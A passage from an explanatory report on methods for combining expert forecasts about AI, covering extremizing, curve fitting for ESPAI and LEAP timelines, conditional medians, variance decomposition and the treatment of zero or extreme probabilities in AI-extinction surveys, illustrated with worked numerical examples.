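d = k × (√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

This factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten. It approaches √3, or 1.73, for very large panels because the analyst has to allow for the possibility that the experts all know the same thing. In the coin example, the average of 2/3 is one-sixth above the prior of 1/2, so a factor of 1.29 gives 71.5%. That is too high if the experts watched the same flip and too low if they watched different ones, but the error is limited either way.

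Neyman and Roughgarden measure a method by how much it reduces the expected squared error compared with reporting the prior. Someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve 100% of the possible reduction.

| Experts | Guaranteed by trusting one at random | Guaranteed by averaging | Guaranteed by averaging and extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

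For two experts, no method can guarantee more than 76% of the possible reduction, even if the analyst knows the prior. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the panel grows, to about 2.6% for 100 experts, so the theorem guarantees very little for a large survey of AI researchers.

The theorem also covers arithmetic averages, not log-odds. Extremizing an arithmetic average can produce impossible probabilities. If the average is 90% and the prior is 50%, a factor of 1.73 gives 119%. Applying the factor to log-odds avoids this problem, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

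### Moving back towards the prior

Sometimes the average forecast is too far from the prior, and the analyst should move it back. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) calls this anti-extremizing. It separates what experts know into the prior, each expert's private evidence, and evidence that all the experts have seen but the analyst hasn't. Averaging gives the prior too much weight, because every expert's forecast already includes it, and extremizing corrects for this. But averaging can also give too much weight to the shared evidence, which may require anti-extremizing.

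They illustrate this with loans that either default or don't, but the coin of unknown bias works the same way. Suppose two experts each see two flips. The first sees two heads and puts the chance of heads at 75%, and the second sees a head and a tail and puts it at 50%. The average is 62.5%. If the experts saw no flips in common, the panel has seen three heads and one tail, and the chance of heads should be 66.7%, so the analyst should extremize the average.

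Now suppose the experts shared one of their two flips. The first expert saw only heads, so the shared flip must have been a head, and the second expert's private flip must have been the tail. Together they have seen two heads and one tail, so the right answer is 60%, and the analyst should move the average down. If the second expert had also said 3/4, the panel would have seen three heads in three flips, and the right answer would be 80%. With the same overlap, the analyst may therefore need to extremize when the experts agree and anti-extremize when they disagree.

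Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on more than a million home loans and about 73,000 used cars, combining three statistical models' predictions of which loans would default and which cars would be defective. The best version of their method moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases and toward it in the rest. It beat the simple average but was only slightly better than a simpler formula that extremizes log-odds. On the loans, the logarithmic scores (lower is better) were 0.2327 for their method, 0.2329 for the simpler formula and 0.2347 for the average. The researchers could fit their method to thousands of known outcomes, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

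### Results from geopolitical tournaments and Metaculus

In the 69-question geopolitical comparison, the extremized geometric mean of odds beat all the unadjusted pools. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar later tested the partial information model on 44 superforecasters' answers to questions such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The test covered 123 events, 23 of which happened. The model's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean. Giving every event a 19% chance would have scored 0.152. The model estimated the overlap for each question separately, without using any outcomes, so its advantage can't come from an extremizing factor chosen in hindsight. But 123 events is a small sample, and the gain over the geometric mean of odds was only 0.005.

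Teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues explain that members of such teams know a lot and share it, so their average leaves out little information. They also report that forecasters who rated their own expertise higher seemed to need less extremizing.

On Metaculus, the results depend on the period and the factor. The table covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

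| Pool | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did almost as well as the best factor in hindsight, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. Extremizing from 36% rather than 50% doubled the improvement in the Brier score and increased the improvement in the logarithmic score by a little over half. But 36% is the share of these questions that resolved yes, which forecasters could not have known at the time.

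Much of the benefit of extremizing may have come from offsetting underconfidence that Metaculus users have since largely corrected. By one measure used on the site, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. Extremizing always helps an underconfident crowd in hindsight, but it can make later forecasts worse if the crowd has become more confident. In an earlier test on about 850 questions, extremizing did not improve on the plain geometric mean of odds. A smaller factor of 1.5 then did better on the more recent questions, but the analyst had chosen it after seeing the first result. In a fairer test, the analyst used whichever factor had worked best on the previous 100 questions. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this method did about as well as the median and the plain geometric mean of odds.

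Metaculus users also share information by seeing the site's current forecast before they answer, which is another reason to expect less from extremizing there.

### Do AI forecasts meet the conditions?

Extremizing is justified if the experts have different evidence, started from the same prior, and give calibrated probabilities. None of these conditions holds well for forecasts about transformative AI.

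AI experts share much of their evidence. They can all look up the same benchmark results, try the same released models and read the same widely discussed essays, and in XPT they also read one another's arguments for months. Some experts, such as company staff who have used unreleased models, have private evidence, but some of LEAP's panel members skip questions because they have such evidence. LEAP's four professions gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys, so there is little sign that each profession has important evidence the others lack.

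Even moderate overlap in what experts know greatly reduces the value of a large panel. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' model, the total weight on k interchangeable experts is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between what they know. This total is a rough guide to the extremizing factor. For 1,000 experts, it is 1,000 if the correlation is 0, 2.0 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. A survey of a thousand AI researchers might therefore justify a factor close to 1, but nobody has measured the correlation.

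The lack of an agreed prior is a more serious problem, because it leaves even the direction of the adjustment uncertain. XPT's final median forecasts for extinction caused by AI were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Treating these as two forecasts and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.07%. The table shows the results of extremizing this figure by a factor of 1.5 with three different priors.

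| Prior | Extremized probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% |

The highest of these answers is about thirty times the lowest and is above both groups' medians. The simpler formula assumes a prior of 50%, which is hard to defend for human extinction. The other two priors resemble the rival starting assumptions in the adversarial collaboration, so an analyst who picks one of them takes a side in that dispute.

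The method that estimates overlap from disagreement would also give wrong results when forecasters start from different assumptions. In December 2024, the middle half of ESPAI's answers about AI catastrophe ran from 1% to 25%. People who have read the same papers can give answers this far apart if they started from different assumptions or understood the question differently. The partial information model would treat the whole range as a difference in evidence, which would lead to a large extremizing factor.

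No one can yet check whether these experts are calibrated about events in 2100. If they are overconfident, extremizing makes their pooled forecast worse. It is therefore safer not to extremize long-run forecasts of catastrophe. Extremizing is more promising for short-run questions about AI, because an analyst could fit the extremizing factor to resolved questions and test it on later ones from the same panel.

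### Asking what others will say

Another approach is to measure the shared evidence by also asking each expert to predict the other experts' average forecast. An expert's prediction will account for any evidence they know everyone has seen. When the panel's actual average differs from what its members predicted, the difference must come from private evidence that they didn't know others had.

Suppose the coin of unknown bias actually lands heads 40% of the time. A large panel watches one flip together, which lands heads, and then each member watches one more flip alone. About 40% of them see a second head and forecast 75%, and the other 60% see a tail and forecast 50%. Their average forecast is 60%, which is too high because the shared head raised every member's forecast. Extremizing would move the average further from 50%, and so even further above the correct answer of 40%.

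The second answers reveal the mistake. Members who said 3/4 think a colleague's private flip has a 75% chance of being heads, so they expect the others to average 68.75%. Members who said 1/2 expect 62.5%. The average prediction is 65%, five points above the actual average of 60%, so the private flips must have produced more tails than the members expected. The analyst can correct for this with

corrected forecast = average forecast + m × (average forecast − average prediction)

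The multiplier m measures how strongly the experts rely on shared evidence, and the analyst can estimate it from the same answers without knowing what evidence the panel shared. Members whose own forecasts differ by 25 points give predictions that differ by 6.25 points, so m is 25 / 6.25, or 4. The corrected forecast is 60% + 4 × (60% − 65%), or 40%. A related method for yes-or-no votes, the "surprisingly popular" rule, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

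The correction is sensitive to errors in the predictions. If every member had predicted three points too high, the average prediction would be 68% and the corrected forecast would fall from 40% to 28%. The reciprocal-scoring experiment suggests that people can predict others' answers well on ordinary questions, but in the XPT those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The formula would count this overestimate as private evidence that the risk is low, and would reduce the pooled risk for no good reason.

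XPT forecasters also predicted other people's forecasts, so researchers could try the correction on XPT questions as they resolve. LEAP's question about rapid progress wouldn't work for this because panelists predict how the panel will vote in 2030, not what the other members forecast today.

The analyst can more directly solve this by collecting the evidence itself and counting each piece once. Experts may prefer to keep what they know to themselves, but Neyman and Roughgarden describe a way to pay them for sharing it. The organisers assign experts to teams, announce the teams only after each expert has decided whether to reveal their evidence, and pay each team for predicting the organisers' final belief. Revealing the evidence is every expert's best choice, whatever their team, if and only if the projective substitutes condition holds. As with reciprocal scoring, the organisers can pay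 without waiting for the event, but the result is only as good as their judgement of the evidence.

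## Combining whole timelines

The pooling formulas for single events take one probability from each expert, but a timeline has a probability for every year, and no survey can ask for all of them. ESPAI asks each respondent for three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

### From three answers to a curve

Half of ESPAI's respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, so the analyst can't pool the raw answers and has to combine full curves instead. Even the people who gave probabilities gave them for different years, because the survey asks about the next 40 years for HLMI and the next 50 for FAOL. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the original paper on the 2023 round, explains that this mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey and was kept for consistency.

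They fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. Its cumulative probability after t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

The shape k determines how lopsided the curve is, the scale θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(k) makes it approach 100%. An analyst can adjust only k and θ, so the curve can pass through two of the points but will usually miss the third.

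Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100, the median answers in 2023. The years are evenly spaced, but a gamma curve always takes longer to climb from 50% to 90% than from 10% to 50%. The gamma curve through the first two points has a shape of 6.5 and a scale of 11.3, and it reaches 90% after 112 years instead of 100. The curve through the first and last points reaches 50% after about 65 years instead of 70.

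The analyst therefore needs a rule for distributing the error among the stated probabilities. The ESPAI team chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, and Adamczewski shows that this can badly distort the ends of the curve. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it more than 99.98%. The squared difference is about 0.01, the same as if the respondent had said 50% and the curve 60%. But moving from 90% to the fitted value raises the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1, while moving from 50% to 60% raises them only from 1:1 to 1.5:1.

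Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

This is the logarithmic score the respondent would expect the fitted curve to get. The first error raises the loss above that of a perfect fit by more than 25 times as much as the second does.

When a gamma curve could not fit all three answers, minimising the squared error tended to produce a curve that matched two of them closely and the third poorly. In the worst fits, the poorly matched answer was always the 10% or 90% point. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He also tried his own curves, which pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves for the survey.

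The combined curve hardly changed when he switched to the log loss, to his exact curves, or to other standard families such as the Weibull distribution. He doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

A single respondent's curve can still depend heavily on the family. A respondent who gave the median answers for FAOL, again a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50, would reach 50% after about 160 years on a gamma curve, 140 on a Weibull curve and 230 on a lognormal curve. The answers give no reason to prefer any of the three. The survey's 50% date for FAOL, 2116, is well beyond the last year the probability half was asked about, so it depends partly on the analyst's extrapolation.

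### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every expert has a curve, the analyst can combine the curves in two ways. One is to average the probabilities that the experts give for a particular year, such as 2050. The other is to average the years in which their curves reach a particular probability, such as 50%.

Suppose expert A's curve rises in a straight line from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2050, and expert B's rises from 0% in 2040 to 100% in 2120.

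| | Expert A | Expert B | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of 10% chance | 2032 | 2048 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Year of 50% chance | 2040 | 2080 | 2048 | 2060 |
| Year of 90% chance | 2048 | 2112 | 2104 | 2080 |
| Chance by 2050 | 100% | 12.5% | 56% | 30% |

A gives a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2048 and B gives 10%, so averaging their probabilities puts the 50% point at 2048. Averaging the years in which they reach 50%, 2040 and 2080, puts it at 2060. The mean arrival date is 2060 either way, but averaging probabilities produces a much wider curve. That curve takes 70 years to go from 10% to 90%, while the one from averaging years takes 40, the average of A's 16 and B's 64.

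If one of the experts is right and the analyst can't tell which, averaging their probabilities is correct, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean is correct for rival models of a single event. Averaging the years instead produces a compromise forecast that A and B may both find implausible. Averaging the years makes more sense if the experts agree about how uncertain the date is but each places the whole curve somewhat too early or too late. For example, if two curves each span 20 years and are centred on 2040 and 2060, averaging the years gives another 20-year curve centred on 2050.

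*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging the probabilities from well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated forecast. The averaged forecast is generally too spread out. This objection is weaker for AI timelines because nobody knows whether the experts are well calibrated about dates decades away. If they are overconfident, the extra spread makes the averaged forecast more realistic.

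A few very late answers can make the mean year useless, because respondents can't put a milestone earlier than today but can put it as late as they like. The table shows answers from the ESPAI respondents who were asked to give years.

| Years until | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 | 41 | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance | 20 | 1,310 | 70 | 784,000 |
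| 90% chance | 50 | 457,000 | 100 | 1,010,000 |

The enormous means probably come from a few people. When someone wrote "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years. Roughly 390 people received the FAOL question in this form, so three such answers would raise the mean to nearly 800,000 years. If the team had entered a billion years instead, the mean would have been about ten times as large. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem because a person who says "never" contributes 0% for every year, whatever number stands in for "never".

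The median gives the same combined curve in both directions, at least for an odd number of experts whose curves rise continuously. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not written down a proof. To prove it, suppose the median probability for 2060 is at least 50%. Then more than half of the experts give at least 50% by 2060. Their curves reach 50% in 2060 or earlier, so the median of the 50% years is also 2060 or earlier. The same argument works in reverse, and for any other year and probability.

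With an even number of experts, the usual median averages the middle two answers, so the two directions can give different results. For A and B, the median is the same as the mean, and the combined date is 2048 in one direction and 2060 in the other. In a survey of hundreds of people, the middle two answers are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

The median can also make a panel look too certain. Suppose a third expert, C, has a curve that rises linearly from 0% in 2050 to 100% in 2070. The median curve then reaches 50% in 2060 and 100% in 2070, even though B gives a 62.5% chance that the event comes after 2070. The average of the three curves is 79% in 2070.

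### The 2023 survey reanalysed

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI changed the curve family, the pool and the treatment of HLMI and FAOL all at once. The table compares his result with the original method's curves.

| Milestone | Curves | Pool | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
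| HLMI and FAOL merged | Exact fit | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for HLMI matches the original paper, but the one for FAOL differs by six years. Grace and colleagues published 2116, which Adamczewski also gives elsewhere in his text. The curve is so flat around that time that the difference probably amounts to no more than three percentage points. In the original paper, the curves reach 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

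The 2073 date comes almost entirely from merging the two milestones, HLMI and FAOL. When Adamczewski kept them separate but still used the median and his own curves, the 50% dates were very close to the published ones. Someone who rejects the merger therefore has little reason to use the 2073 date.

The choice of pool mainly affects the early and late parts of the curve. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. Most respondents' FAOL curves are close to 100% by 2500, but a substantial minority still give low probabilities for that year, which keeps the mean from reaching 80% until 2843. The median reaches 80% sooner because a minority can't hold it down.

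The difference at the early end is visible even in the raw answers of people who gave probabilities, before any curve fitting.

| Chance within | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 18.3% | 0% | 6.0% |
| 20 years | 30% | 34.7% | 2% | 12.3% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 54.6% | 10% | 24.7% |

These respondents' median estimate of the chance of full automation within ten years is 0%, although at least 15% of them gave a chance of 10% or more. Only the mean, 6%, reflects those higher estimates.

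Adamczewski rates both the importance of his changes and his confidence that they are improvements:

| Change | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of experts' curves | High | Very high |
| Merge HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High | Very low |
| Use curves that fit all three answers | Minimal | High |

He chose the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions, which is convenient but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The mean of the probabilities is a better default for decisions that depend on very early or very late arrival, and a survey report can easily include both.

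### Experts who think it may never happen

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so fitting one assumes that the respondent thinks the milestone is bound to happen eventually. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it never will needs a curve that levels off at 70%. If q is the probability that the event ever happens and G(t) is the probability that it has happened by year t, assuming it ever does, the overall curve is

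F(t) = q × G(t)

Suppose this person's conditional median, the date by which G reaches 50%, is 2050. Their overall probability for 2050 is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Their overall median comes later, when G reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A person whose q is below 50% has no overall median. An analyst taking the median date of a panel should still include that person and count their answer as later than every date.

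Leaving out the experts who say "never" changes what the average measures. If eight out of ten experts give an event a 50% chance of happening by 2050 and the other two say it will never happen, the average probability is 40%. Without those two, it is 50%, but this describes only the experts who expect the event.

LEAP's 2050 for AGI is a conditional median, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each point on the conditional curve by 80% gives a rough overall curve:

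| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall curve reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' medians, an 80% chance of AGI and a date of 2047 if it arrives, likewise imply about a 40% chance by 2047. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore overstates a 40% chance as an even one.

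These figures are only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' overall probabilities. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it an 80%, 30% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall probabilities for 2050 are 76%, 24% and 15%, with a median of 24%. If their conditional answers were instead 50%, 80% and 30%, respectively, the two medians would be the same, but the median overall probability would be 47.5%.

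A conditional median also gives sceptics a surprisingly large influence on the date. An expert who sees only a 5% chance of AGI before 2100 still supplies a year for that case, and that year counts as much as anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid both problems by pooling the experts' overall probabilities and publishing the resulting curve beside the conditional one.

ESPAI's HLMI dates are conditional too, since respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that prevented HLMI by 2047, the overall probability of HLMI by that year would be 45% rather than 50%.

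### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

In the original chart of the 2023 ESPAI results, the narrow shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same population had answered, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner than in 2022 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski says a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, and shows the middle half of the curves instead.

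Even that wider band doesn't tell readers how much of the spread in a pooled forecast comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Averaging probabilities gives a curve whose variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their mean dates. Expert A's dates are spread evenly over 20 years, for a variance of 20²/12, or 33. Expert B's are spread over 80 years, for a variance of 533. The average is 283. Their mean dates, 2040 and 2080, are each 20 years from the overall mean of 2060, which adds 20², or 400. The total is 683, a standard deviation of 26 years, and disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance. The curve made by averaging years has a variance of only 208 because it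 leaves out the disagreement.

If any expert thinks that the event may never happen, the variance in years is infinite or depends on an arbitrary stand-in for "never". The analyst can then pick a year and decompose the probability that the event has happened by then. If pᵢ is expert i's probability and p̄ is the average, the formula becomes

p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

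For 2050, A's 100% and B's 12.5% give a total of 0.246, of which 0.055 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 0.191 from disagreement. Disagreement accounts for 78% of this total, but only 59% of the variance in dates.

Karger and colleagues applied the law of total variance to the economic survey that ran from October 2025 through February 2026. They asked economists for low, middle and high forecasts of several quantities, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, and fitted a distribution to each set of answers. They then used these distributions and each economist's probability of rapid progress to calculate the forecast that economist's answers implied for slow or moderate progress. This let them divide the variance into four parts. The table gives each part's share for growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) and for labour force participation, the share of adults who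 are working or looking for work.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given speed | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the speed | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the speed | 0.3% | 0.2% |

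Disagreement of both kinds accounts for about 16% of the variance in the pooled forecast for growth in 2030. For participation, its share rises from about 12% in 2030 to about 40% in 2050. The pooled forecast for growth in 2030 has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It would be 0.6 points with disagreement alone and 1.4 with only the economists' own uncertainty. For participation in 2050, the standard deviation is 6.7 points, and it would be 4.3 with disagreement alone and 5.2 with only uncertainty.

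Settling every disagreement among these economists about growth in 2030 would therefore leave a government with most of its uncertainty about that growth. Finding out which economists are right about participation in 2050 would help it much more.

Karger and colleagues also conclude that the economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI rather than economics. Their own figures help explain the result. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median growth forecast for 2030 is 3.3% a year if progress is rapid and 2.0% if it is slow. Shifting the 13.3 points between those two probabilities from slow to rapid progress therefore raises expected growth by only 0.17 percentage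 points. But when the economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The method understates disagreement about speed because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. The economists were much more divided about slow progress, and the middle half gave it a probability between 16.8% and 60%. The median growth forecast under moderate progress is 2.6%, so moving 43 points of probability from slow to moderate raises expected growth by 0.26 percentage points, more than the disagreement about rapid progress does. The decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about economic effects. But the main conclusion about growth in 2030 probably still holds, because 0.26 points is less than the spread of forecasts within any of the three scenarios, where the middle half covers between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

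A second problem, which is harder to measure, is that two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different things. The scenario combines research, software and robotics and sets only a minimum for each, so one economist may expect AI to barely reach those minimums while the other expects it to go far beyond them. Their forecasts would then differ because they disagree about AI, but the method would again count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is limited, because the written explanations suggest that most economists understood the scenarios in similar ways.

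The results also leave out some economists and some extreme outcomes. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 5% growth in that case, and expects 2.5% overall. The gap between the scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of at least 1.25 points. If the same person is 80% sure that growth will be between 1.2% and 3.8%, that range implies a standard deviation of only 1.0, and no forecast for slower progress can reconcile the answers. Karger and colleagues dropped such cases, which they say made up 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question.

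They also capped growth at 10% a year to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance, although some experts forecast growth well above that. The cap makes the shares more stable but reduces the measured disagreement between people who expect explosive economic growth and people who don't.

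## Very small and very large probabilities

Extreme answers are harder to handle in forecasts of human extinction than in forecasts of economic growth, because many more people give them. Some experts answer 0% and others 50% or more, and the pooled figure depends heavily on how the analyst treats these answers.

Suppose ten experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 9.5%, the median is 3.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.0%. The 50% forecast accounts for more than half of the arithmetic mean, which would still be 5% if the other nine experts all said 0%.

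Suppose the most optimistic expert changes their answer from 0.1% to zero. The arithmetic mean falls from 9.46% to 9.45% and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.0% to zero, because one of the odds in the product is now zero. Similarly, a single answer of 100% raises the result to 100%. If a panel contains both answers, the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

If one expert gives a probability of zero, the pooled odds are zero however large the panel is. A very small probability lowers the pooled odds less than a zero does, and its effect shrinks as the panel grows. If one expert's odds fall to a tenth of what they were, the pooled odds of a panel of n people are multiplied by 10^(−1/n), which is 0.79 for ten people and 0.998 for a thousand.

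Forecasters on real panels often give probabilities at or near zero. The 5th percentile of ESPAI's 2023 answers on extinction was 0%, so at least about 5% of researchers gave zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds exact zeros in all four categories of extinction risk it examines in XPT, mostly from superforecasters. In one set of 161 predictions, 13 were no larger than 1.28 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in eight trillion. If the other 148 predictions had all been 1%, 13 predictions of that size would lower the geometric mean of odds to 0.13%.

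### Dropping, capping and trimming

The table shows what the common remedies do to the ten-person panel after the lowest answer has become zero.

| Treatment | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, zero dropped | 4.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zero replaced by 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zero replaced by 0.01% | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zero replaced by one in a million | 1.5% |
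| Geometric mean of odds, zero replaced by one in a trillion | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, highest and lowest answers dropped | 3.0% |
| Arithmetic mean, highest and lowest answers dropped | 5.6% |
| Median | 3.5% |

Dropping the zero raised the pooled risk from 3.0% to 4.3%, even though the expert had become more confident that humanity will survive. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* drops zeros on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, but supposes that the forecasters who gave them meant an astronomically low risk. If so, dropping the zeros removes the forecasters with the lowest estimates. Most of those forecasters were superforecasters, so dropping them also makes superforecasters as a group look more worried than they are.

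Replacing extreme answers with a less extreme limit, which statisticians call winsorizing, keeps everyone in the panel. But someone has to choose the limit, and an expert who answered "zero" might have meant one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. In the table, that choice changes the result by a factor of six. Even in a survey as large as ESPAI, lowering the limit from 0.1% to one in a million would cut the pooled odds by 29% if exactly 5% of the researchers gave zero. An analyst can try to avoid the choice by using a percentile as the limit, for example by raising every answer below the 5th percentile to that value. This would have changed nothing in the 2023 survey, because the 5th percentile was 0%.

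Trimming drops the same number of answers from each end. When most answers are small, this can lower the arithmetic mean, because the highest answers can be far above the middle while the lowest are only slightly below it. Here, dropping one answer from each end lowers the mean from 9.5% to 5.6%, and dropping two lowers it to 4.0%. The median is the limiting case, in which only the middle one or two answers remain.

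Whether trimming is acceptable depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) contrast superforecasting, in which forecasters try to catch most events with few false alarms, with the approach of its critic Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who would accept many false alarms to get a warning of systemic risk. An analyst who trims the most worried experts has chosen fewer false alarms, and readers can't see that choice in the published average.

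The remaining option is to publish the whole distribution. This leaves the pooling to readers, but the analyst still decides what they see. A chart of the middle half of the answers would hide both the researchers who said zero and those who said 70%. It helps to add the share of experts who gave answers above a few fixed levels, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, because those shares don't depend on what anyone meant by zero.

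### The cap implied by the arithmetic mean

Adamczewski ran into the same problem with ESPAI's timelines. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and many respondents had themselves entered 0% or 100%. Computer arithmetic also added a bias, because a computer can store 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Very high probabilities therefore turn into certainties sooner than equally extreme low ones turn into zeros.

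He then tried caps of different sizes. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary arithmetic mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. Adamczewski considers this cap extreme. ESPAI had itself asked for 10% and 90% dates, so it would be odd to distrust all probabilities beyond those levels. He doesn't recommend a capped mean as a headline figure either, because the choice of cap is very subjective and has a large effect on the result.

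The comparison was informal and applies to timelines, where many answers lie near both ends of the probability scale, but not to small risks. With the same cap, the ten-person panel's geometric mean of odds would be 13.1%, well above its arithmetic mean of 9.5%. To match the arithmetic mean, an analyst would have to raise the seven lowest answers to about 6%. This milder cap would still erase the difference between answers of 5% and 0.1%.

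### ESPAI's extinction answers

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each participant one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third repeated the first with a 100-year limit. The last two describe narrower events, so consistent respondents would not give them higher probabilities than the first. The widely quoted median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the first question.

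Given these two figures, the upper half of the answers must average at least 27%, because the lower half, all at 5% or less, can add at most 2.5 points to the mean. The December 2024 round had a median of 10%, a mean of 18.3%, and quartiles of 1% and 25%. By the same reasoning, the most worried quarter must average at least 37% and supply at least half of the mean, so quoting 18.3% as "what researchers think" mostly reports that quarter's answers.

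*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the first question before the event. The study lists differences from the survey, including the self-selected audience, two more years of AI progress, and a format in which people chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number. Ranges prevent exact zeros, but they give everyone in the lowest range the same value, however small a risk they had in mind.

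### Percentages and odds

An answer of 2% may not mean much if the same person would have given a very different answer in another format. The Forecasting Research Institute found how large this effect can be when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside XPT, recruiting them through Prolific, a platform that supplies survey participants. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained that these people first gave percentages, and that their medians were close to those of the tournament's participants. The researchers then went back to the same group, showed them eight or ten low-probability events, such as being struck by lightning, with the known probability of each, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

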